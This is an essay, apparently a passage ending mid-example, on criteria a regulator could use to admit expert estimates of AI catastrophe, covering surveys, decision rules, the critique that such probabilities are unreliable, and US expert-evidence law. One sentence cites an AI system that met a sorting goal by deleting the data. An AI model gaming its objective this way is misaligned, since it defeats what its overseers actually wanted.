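# Criteria for admitting expert probability estimates of AI catastrophe into a regulator's risk range

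## Why the choice of estimates can decide the outcome

Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters sometimes estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People in the field call this number p(doom). No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases the way an insurer can for house fires. The estimates rest on judgement and vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

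When experts disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe, a regulator that must keep the risk below some limit can either pick one estimate and defend it or test a whole range of estimates against the limit. If it uses a range, someone must decide which estimates to include. The conditions an estimate must meet are the regulator's admission criteria, and the estimates that meet them, from lowest to highest, form its admissible range.

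### The parts of an estimate

A percentage is of little use to a regulator unless the estimate also specifies the event, the date by which it would happen, and the assumptions behind the forecast.

A probability estimate depends on how the event is defined, more than casual use of p(doom) suggests. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did not agree on which AI risks concerned them most. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much the definition can change the number. It reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and forecasters who answer questions about AI in repeated waves. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI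 would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, the median for 2050 was 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI was assumed to progress.

The definition of catastrophe can also change when an estimate is repeated. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), gave the median view in a well-known survey of AI researchers as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The researchers had answered a question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. That question also covers outcomes in which AI systems take permanent control but leave people alive, which Scher's wording excludes.

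Dates can also be misreported or missing. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. Its opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an interview in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Without one, there is no way to tell whether his estimate is compatible with Hubinger's.

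The same paper relays an estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI with all its parts in place: 70% within three years, on the assumption that there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Assumptions can do as much work as the choice of expert. LEAP asked its panel to suppose either slow progress to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert then gave these probabilities for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

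| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's figures for the same event thus differ by a factor of 125. If a forecaster held these medians as her own view for 2100 and thought no other speed possible, her overall risk estimate would be 2% + 8% × *q*, where *q* is her probability of rapid progress. The total passes 5% once *q* exceeds 0.375. Her view of how fast AI will develop would therefore determine whether her estimate passes 5%, even if her view of how dangerous fast AI is stayed the same.

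Regulators should be especially wary of estimates that assume regulators will act. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. A low estimate made on this basis is not an argument against such rules, because it assumes that someone will introduce them. Williams's 70% estimate assumes no intervention, so it is the right kind of estimate for an agency deciding whether to intervene, even if the number itself is wrong.

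### From a range to a decision

The tolerance limit, *T*, is the highest probability of catastrophe the regulator will accept. It must refer to the same event and the same period as the estimates, since a limit for one year is not directly comparable to an estimate for a century. How high *T* should be is a political and ethical question that expertise in AI does not settle.

One reason to use a range is that a single figure is hard to justify when experts disagree. If half the experts believe the probability of catastrophe is 1% and the other half believe it is 20%, the midpoint is 10.5%, which none of them believes and which may not correspond to any coherent picture of how AI will develop. A range shows the disagreement, but not how many experts hold each view. A range from 1% to 20% looks the same whether one expert or fifty gave the upper estimate.

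Suppose the regulator has admitted *n* estimates, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with lowest value *L* and highest value *H*. It can use them in at least three ways.

The regulator can average the estimates to get *A* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. The activity under review passes if *A* is no higher than the threshold *T*.

The regulator can apply the worst-case rule, which compares only the highest admitted estimate, *H*, with the limit, *T*. The activity passes only if *H* does not exceed *T*.

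The regulator can also take a weighted mix of the two ends, *M* = *a* × *H* + (1 − *a*) × *L*, and compare *M* with *T*. It fixes *a* beforehand, between 0 and 1, according to how cautious it wants to be. Setting *a* = 1 gives the worst-case rule, and setting *a* = 0 counts only the most optimistic estimate. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this kind of mix in 1951 for choices in which the probabilities are unknown.

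These rules can respond differently to the same evidence. In an invented example, nine experts put the risk at 1%, a tenth expert puts it at 20%, and the limit is 5%. The limit is illustrative, not a recommendation.

| Admitted estimates | Average | Worst case | Mix with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 2.9% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Eight at 1%, one at 20% | 3.1% | 20% | 10.5% |

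Without the tenth expert, the activity passes under every rule. With her, it still passes under averaging, at 2.9%, but fails under the worst-case rule, at four times the limit. The mix gives 1% + 19% × *a*, so the activity fails under it if *a* exceeds 4/19, or about 0.21. A regulator that applies the worst-case rule therefore decides the outcome when it decides whether the tenth expert qualifies.

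Dropping one low estimate changes nothing under the worst-case rule, as the last row shows. It also changes nothing under the mix, because eight other experts still put the bottom of the range at 1%. It raises the average slightly, but a regulator that averages would have to drop six of the nine low estimates before the activity failed. The activity would also fail if the regulator admitted an estimate above 41% alongside the nine low ones, because the average of the ten would then exceed 5%.

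A low estimate does matter under the mix if it extends the range downwards. With *a* = 0.25, the ten estimates give 5.75%, and the activity fails. If an eleventh expert puts the risk at zero, *L* falls to 0% and the mix to exactly 5%, so the activity passes. But her effect is limited, because an estimate that starts at 1% can fall by at most one percentage point, while it can rise by 99.

Which estimates are admitted affects the outcome only when the limit, *T*, falls between the results that the rival sets of estimates would produce. In the example, the activity fails under every rule at a limit of 0.5%, with or without the tenth expert, and always passes at a limit of 25%.

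### How far apart published estimates are

Rival sets of estimates of AI catastrophe differ so widely that most limits anyone might propose would fall between them. The largest polls of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest round had 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The Czech site Smartmania dates the survey to December 2024 and its publication to September 2026 (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). It reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the risk of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. The commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey without naming it. That survey has the same median, and a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less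 and another quarter at 25% or more, some of them at 100%.

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, according to Smartmania, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The median doubled from 5% the year before to 10%, while the mean, previously 16.2%, moved by less than two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many answers are 5% or 10%, a modest shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other.

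The 2023 round also shows how wording affects the answers. One version of the question, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because that question gives no date, the answers to it, probably the most quoted numbers in the debate, are incomplete as estimates. AI Impacts uses four versions of the extinction question, according to its methods *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this severe.

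Suppose a regulator admitted all 1,321 answers to the question quoted above, which run from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The worst-case rule would forbid the activity under any limit below 100%. The weighted mix would equal *a*, the regulator's own setting for caution, so the researchers' answers would not affect the result. Under a limit of 5%, the mean of 16.2% would fail and the median of 5% would pass.

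Trimming the extremes does not fix the worst-case rule. If the regulator discards the top and bottom 5% of the 2023 answers, the highest remaining estimate is still 70%. If it discards the top quarter of the December 2024 answers, the highest is about 25%. To bring that survey within a 5% limit, it would have to exclude more than half of the researchers, and it would need a better reason for doing so than their high estimates.

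Smaller and newer surveys have not narrowed the range of estimates. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts to a question that did specify a date: whether advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some held that too little is known for any estimate, an answer that none of the three rules accommodates. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that brought AI specialists together with practised forecasters, also still disagreed widely at the end.

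Other surveys yield no probability estimates that could enter a range. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a poll in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, which is a preference about policy. This may be the poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in early October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. "Very plausible" could mean 10% to one respondent and 80% to another, and a major risk need not mean a catastrophe.

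The choice of respondents can shift the numbers as much as anything. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began, and their mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap from the researchers' 16.2% largely to self-selection, differences between the two groups, changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Estimates can also come from language models. The work that describes the spread of the 2023 answers is mainly a study of 241 language models, each of which answered the same question with a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation. A regulator without admission criteria would have no stated ground for excluding the models' answers.

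### The two errors

Admission criteria can fail by letting in a worthless estimate, meaning one with no reasoning behind it, one from a person with no relevant knowledge, or one picked to sway the decision. They can also fail by excluding a sound estimate, perhaps because its author lacks the expected credentials or because the figure looks extreme. Stricter criteria are less likely to admit a worthless estimate but more likely to exclude a sound one.

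The harm from wrongly admitting or excluding an estimate depends on the decision rule. In the ten-expert example, the worst-case rule bases the decision on the 20% estimate. If that estimate is worthless and the true risk is 1%, admitting it blocks an acceptable activity, and the public loses its benefits. If the estimate is sound, excluding it permits an activity whose risk is four times the limit. Errors about the nine low estimates have no effect as long as the 20% remains. Under averaging, one bad estimate does limited harm, but many bad estimates can leave a sound warning with almost no influence on the result. Adding ninety worthless estimates of 1% would lower the average from 2.9% to about 1.2%.

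A regulator that gave every high estimate the benefit of the doubt would forbid everything, because any large survey of researchers includes somebody who answers 100%. Whoever named the highest figure would in effect make the regulator's decisions. There is a reasonable argument that excluding a sound high estimate is the worse mistake, because extinction is final, whereas a regulator can lift a ban when better evidence arrives. But mistaken alarm also does harm. TVW reports that some sceptics expect rules built on doomsday scenarios to favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

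Under the worst-case rule, an additional criterion either makes approval more likely or makes no difference, because removing estimates from a set can never raise its highest value. A company that wants approval therefore has a reason to press for strict criteria, and its opponents for loose ones, whatever either side thinks of the evidence. Averaging creates no such fixed incentive, because the estimates that a criterion removes may lie above or below the mean. If no estimate meets the criteria, the regulator has no range, and none of the three rules can be applied.

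## Whether to admit any probability of AI catastrophe

A regulator could avoid choosing among estimates by rejecting all of them. The fullest argument for doing so is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first published in 2024. They reissued it in October 2026 and wrote in a new preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. By existential risk they mostly mean human extinction. They object only to using the estimates in public policy, not to researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using the results for their own decisions.

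### Why they call the numbers guesses

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past events, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

Past events help in estimating a probability only if they resemble the event in question. For car accidents, choosing a different comparison group (a "reference class") might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, so a forecaster had to decide whether a Greek exit was more like a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue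 that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether people could control it.

Theory can sometimes replace experience, as it does with asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size rises, so scientists can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, indicate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable physical system for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need from an assumed number of computations in the brain. Even if they are right, their estimates provide no evidence about loss of control.

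The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-run questions, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind, but they found little beyond speculation in the participants' written reasons, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and kills everyone by accident. They also don't think a good forecasting record helps, because by their calculation it could take a hundred million forecasts or more to detect someone who habitually overstates very rare risks.

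People with quite different views of AI share some of this doubt. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of AI's dangers since leaving Google, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks low estimates are probably closer to the truth, but she too takes the spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless" (The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026).

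The blogger titotal discusses some experimental evidence in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. These respondents were not specialists. The examples may also have pulled the second answer too low, just as the percentage format pulled the first too high, but at least one of the two medians must be very wrong.

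### Liberty and the burden of proof

People act on guesses every day, so weak grounds alone would not disqualify a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also rests on a political premise, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts something because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to the people affected, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which outsiders can run and adapt. People and companies that benefit from open models would have to give something up, and they could not examine a forecaster's intuition to see whether the sacrifice was justified.

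They conclude from this that the burden of proof is asymmetric. Most of the biases they discuss would push estimates up. For instance, people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive but mainly because people who call for restrictions rely on high estimates. They say a low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone ever used one to argue for restrictions.

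They also think that giving a number makes it hard to see how little supports it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that most probabilities the public hears from experts, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, so a listener assumes that a 20% chance of extinction does too. It is less clear whether precise numbers bias decision-makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that researchers had rarely tested this common claim rigorously.

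### What they do not reject

The essay's title is more sweeping than its contents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or effects on the economy, because these events happen often enough to show who forecasts them well. The 2026 preface to AI as Normal Technology discloses that Narayanan advises the LEAP expert panel and considers its work extremely valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not deny that a one-off event can have a probability. They call their objection empirical and allow that better-grounded estimates of extinction are possible in theory, though they do not expect any.

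They also want forecasters to publish a clear account of their process and evidence, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is strong enough. They praise the tournament for doing this. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined answers of many researchers, because these give no such account. That would rule out the AI Impacts medians.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development. In a follow-up, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they argue that governments drastically underinvest in protection against well-grounded AI risks, including AI's contribution to cyberattacks and biological threats. They accept expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of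 a loss by its probability, for biological risk but not for extinction by AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out "speculative" risks in this way and give them lower priority. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the separation, their case against extinction estimates does not cover every AI catastrophe, because a regulator whose definition of catastrophe includes a pandemic started with AI's help could reason from past outbreaks.

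### Can an unprecedented event have a useful probability?

Forecasters reply that officials who refuse to give a number still make estimates, and that calling a risk "negligible" is just a vaguer one. Governments also have to judge some dangers that have almost no precedent. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but leaders must still judge whether a given step would make a second nuclear war more likely.

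Numerical estimates also make it possible to track how opinion changes as evidence arrives. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. A similar record for AI would show which developments forecasters treat as warning signs. That may be more useful to a regulator than the current estimate.

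Numerical estimates can also help a regulator find contradictions in an expert's views. Suppose an expert puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the national grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the cyberattack scenario alone contributes 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

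This is a good defence of asking experts for probabilities, but a weaker defence of relying on their answers. The Ukraine question resolved within three months, and forecasters had other invasions to compare it with. Estimates for AI can also be internally consistent and still be wrong.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, goes further and argues that extinction estimates do have a basis in experience. Tokson, a law professor who published his reply in Lawfare weeks after the original essay, breaks the event into parts that have precedents. AI already beats humans at chess and Go, which bears on whether it will surpass them generally. Existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, like one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. And humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. The estimator then multiplies:

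*p* = P(superhuman AI) × P(it conflicts with human interests, given that it exists) × P(extinction, given both)

The method is valuable for showing where two experts disagree, but it does not resolve the disagreement. If reasonable people differ between 10% and 90% on each of three factors, the product can be anything from 0.1% to 73%. The factors are also easy to misjudge. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six hurdles with even odds at each. Trump won the nomination, probably in part because clearing the early hurdles makes a candidate more likely to clear the later ones.

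### Regulation without reliable numbers

Tokson's main argument does not depend on the quality of the estimates. He writes that governments have regulated in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. If the state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, it would have to give up much of existing law. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in those cases.

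For a possible catastrophe, Tokson recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule needs no probabilities once a regulator has listed the possible outcomes, so it supports regulating without estimates at least as well as it supports admitting them. But Tokson reserves it for technologies with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, so someone must first judge whether the risk is nontrivial. He bases that judgment on expert estimates, saying that a majority of experts gave extinction or its equivalent at least a 10% chance. If he means the survey by Grace and colleagues, that is true for only some versions of the question.

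Another objection is that excluding every estimate does not make the risk small. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader also asked whether policies that should work even when the risk is negligible shouldn't also work when it is high.

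Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, and a restriction costing *C* would remove a share *r* of the risk. On an expected-value calculation, the restriction is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *D* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is *C* / (*r* × *D*). If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the restriction, and the restriction would halve the risk, the break-even probability is 0.2%. In that case, a regulator that admits no estimates and therefore leaves the activity alone acts as it would if it believed the risk was below 0.2%.

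Narayanan and Kapoor answer first that this calculation can justify almost any restriction if *D* is large enough. If the damage is a million times the cost of the restriction, the break-even probability drops to one in 500,000, and nobody can tell whether the true risk of AI extinction is above or below that. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Their second answer is that the burden of proof is on those who want the restriction. A court can acquit for lack of evidence without finding that the defendant is probably innocent, and a government can likewise decline to restrict an activity without claiming it is safe.

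The comparison with a court is fair but limited, because a defendant's liberty does not usually put the rest of the population at risk. Véliz, who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the forecasts are poor, told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. If so, those people could also demand reasons they can examine for being exposed to that risk. The liberty argument explains why a regulator needs good grounds to restrict AI, but it does not justify assuming that an approval puts nobody at risk.

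### The confidence an estimate deserves

Two analysts may both give a candidate a 50% chance of winning, one because she has studied the race closely and found it even, the other because she knows nothing about it. The first has a much better basis for her estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser define confidence as how far an analyst believes she has a sound basis for her estimate, and they divide it into three parts.

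The reliability of the available evidence is how much of an estimate comes from facts about the case instead of the analyst's prior beliefs. The range of reasonable opinion is how widely credible estimates differ. Responsiveness to new information is how much further study would be likely to change an estimate, given the time and money available. An estimate that is unlikely to change deserves more confidence in this respect.

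Friedman and Zeckhauser note that climate projections come from detailed simulations but still differ substantially from one model to another. This weakens Tokson's comparison, because estimates of AI extinction also differ but aren't based on such simulations.

Two decisions about the use of force show how the parts of confidence matter in practice. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of the programme and reported low confidence. President Bush decided not to strike. In 2011 officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. One put the probability at 60% and another at 95%, and President Obama approved the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that the second case had weaker evidence and more disagreement. But waiting was more valuable in the first case,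 because the reactor was years from producing weapons material and analysts could keep studying it. In the second, officials had run out of ways to learn more about the compound, and its occupants might leave.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's paper to support their claim that AI extinction forecasts do badly on evidence and on the range of opinion. They are right by the paper's definitions, but the paper does not treat those failings as grounds for rejecting an estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 highly speculative and open to wide disagreement. They still say that questions like this often have the strongest basis when judged by responsiveness, because more study is unlikely to change the answer in time. Their earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argues that a range of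 probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that few participants in the tournament changed their minds about AI and that little evidence exists that could change them. If so, the case for exclusion has a problem, because a regulator that waits for better estimates may never get them. Responsiveness is a poor test of whose estimates to admit, since a forecaster who ignores all evidence would pass it easily, but it is more useful for deciding when to act.

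The paper gives more support to the liberty argument. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that in standard decision theory, only the probability matters, not the quality of the evidence behind it. They give an ethical reason to consider that quality, which is that many people think public policy should not cause harm without concrete justification. But they apply the same principle to drug approvals, where officials must ask how far they can prove that they are not imposing unnecessary risks. An agency that approves a dangerous AI system could also violate this principle.

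Officials can use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals descriptions of a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a travel restriction, and randomly varied the probability and each of the three parts of confidence. All of these affected the answers. Disagreement among analysts made people more inclined to delay even when further study was unlikely to help. In that case, support for delay averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale when analysts disagreed substantially and 4.31 when they largely agreed. An AI regulator may well be in the same position. The rescue scenario used probabilities of 60% and 75%, however, so the results may not carry over to a 1% risk of extinction. In a second experiment, 1,000 untrained people made political forecasts and rated each one on all three parts of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time,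 which suggests that experts asked for separate ratings would not simply repeat one rating.

### Exclusion or demanding criteria

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that no government should restrict AI because of a number nobody can explain. A regulator can therefore exclude unexplained estimates, but to justify excluding every estimate in advance, it would have to know that none could ever be adequately explained. They may be right that no current estimate of extinction risk is, but a regulator has to examine the estimates to find out, and Narayanan and Kapoor assume that policymakers will do so when they ask for published methods.

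Other sceptics also lean towards examining such claims. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom. It recommends close scrutiny of the pathways to catastrophe and of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims, which is roughly what an admission criterion would require.

The standard for admitting an estimate should rise with the stakes of the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, as with preparing for economic disruption. An estimate too weak to justify a ban might still justify a duty to report accidents. Each admitted estimate should also come with a statement of how much confidence it deserves. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says that expert knowledge has little practical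 value unless its recipients know how sound it is. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that analysts should report intervals when they cannot defend a point prediction, and that governments can still make reasonable choices using those intervals.

Once a regulator has admitted an estimate, the public may assume that the regulator has verified it, and a guess that a regulator appears to endorse is more misleading than a guess on social media. Weak criteria would therefore be worse than excluding all estimates. Strict criteria may leave the regulator with no estimates. It should then say so and justify its decision on other grounds, but it could not claim to have found that the risk is below its limit.

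## How courts screen expert evidence

A regulator that admits only estimates that someone can explain must decide how good the explanation has to be. US federal judges make a similar decision whenever a party wants an expert to testify. The judge first examines the expert's qualifications and reasoning, and the jury hears only the experts who pass.

### From general acceptance to reliability

James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify about the result of an early lie detector test, which inferred deception from changes in blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States* (1923) because the test did not yet have enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists. The court required a method to have gained "general acceptance" in its field. This rule is easy to apply because judges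 only have to decide whether specialists accept a method, not whether it works. But it keeps out sound new methods until specialists accept them, and it lets in poor methods that their own field accepts.

The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two children with birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients and found none that linked the drug to malformations. Eight experts for the families concluded that the drug could cause birth defects, citing animal and test-tube studies, its chemical structure and their own reanalyses of published data. The lower courts rejected their testimony under *Frye*.

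According to a chapter from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research office, all nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced Frye, and six joined Justice Harry Blackmun in setting out a new test. Judges must now assess whether an expert's method is reliable. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) lists four factors from the opinion: whether scientists can test the method and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use. General acceptance remains a fifth factor. Blackmun called the inquiry flexible and the list incomplete. The justices sent the Bendectin case back to the appeals court, which excluded the families' experts again in 1995.

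In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The judge need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed his exposure to PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the equipment he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs and the mice developed tumours. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The Court also held that appeals judges should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can disagree about the same expert without either being reversed.

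*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to all experts, including those who rely on experience. A passenger had died after a minivan's tyre blew out. The family's expert examined the tyre by sight and touch, looked for four signs of misuse, and blamed a defect because he did not find at least two of them. The Court upheld his exclusion, partly because nothing showed that other tyre specialists used his two-sign rule. It held that judges should use the Daubert factors where they suit the kind of expertise, and that an expert must be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work. This decision is the most relevant of the four to AI estimates, which rest mainly on judgement.

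### Who must prove what

Congress and the courts have written the test into Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the text in force since 1 December 2023, which Trial Magazine (2025) prints in full, knowledge, skill, experience, training or education can qualify a person as an expert. The party that offers her testimony must then show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
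- (b) her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) her opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

Cruz (2023) points out in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that the party offering the expert has always had the burden of proof. But the Daubert opinion mentions the standard of proof only in a footnote, according to committee material in Open Casebook. Many judges had left the rule's requirements to the jury instead of ruling on them, so the judiciary's advisory committee added the standard to the rule's text. It also reworded condition (d), and *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments* explains that judges must now check the expert's opinion itself as well as the method in the abstract.

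The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the expert's reasoning, not to the event she predicts. An expert who estimates a 12% chance of catastrophe thinks it probably won't happen, but a judge could still find it more likely than not that she reached that estimate reliably.

A regulator that borrows this wording should specify whether the standard applies to each condition or to all of them together. If an official is 70% sure that each of (b), (c) and (d) is met, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all three are met is 0.7³, or about 34%. She would then admit the estimate if she applied the standard to each condition separately, but not if she applied it to all three together.

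Part of the pressure for the 2023 change came from forensic science. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project for the President's science advisers, asked the committee for a note to stop forensic experts from overstating their results. When he learned that a note can only accompany an amendment, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma". The committee's eventual note, quoted in JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*, says forensic experts should not claim certainty if their method is subjective. That advice would also suit anyone who gives a probability of extinction.

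### A 12% estimate under each factor

Suppose an AI researcher publishes a long argument that, without new regulation, AI has a 12% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. She estimates a 60% chance of superhuman AI by then, a 40% chance that people lose control of it if it exists, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. Multiplying these gives 12%. Her argument has the structure Tokson recommends.

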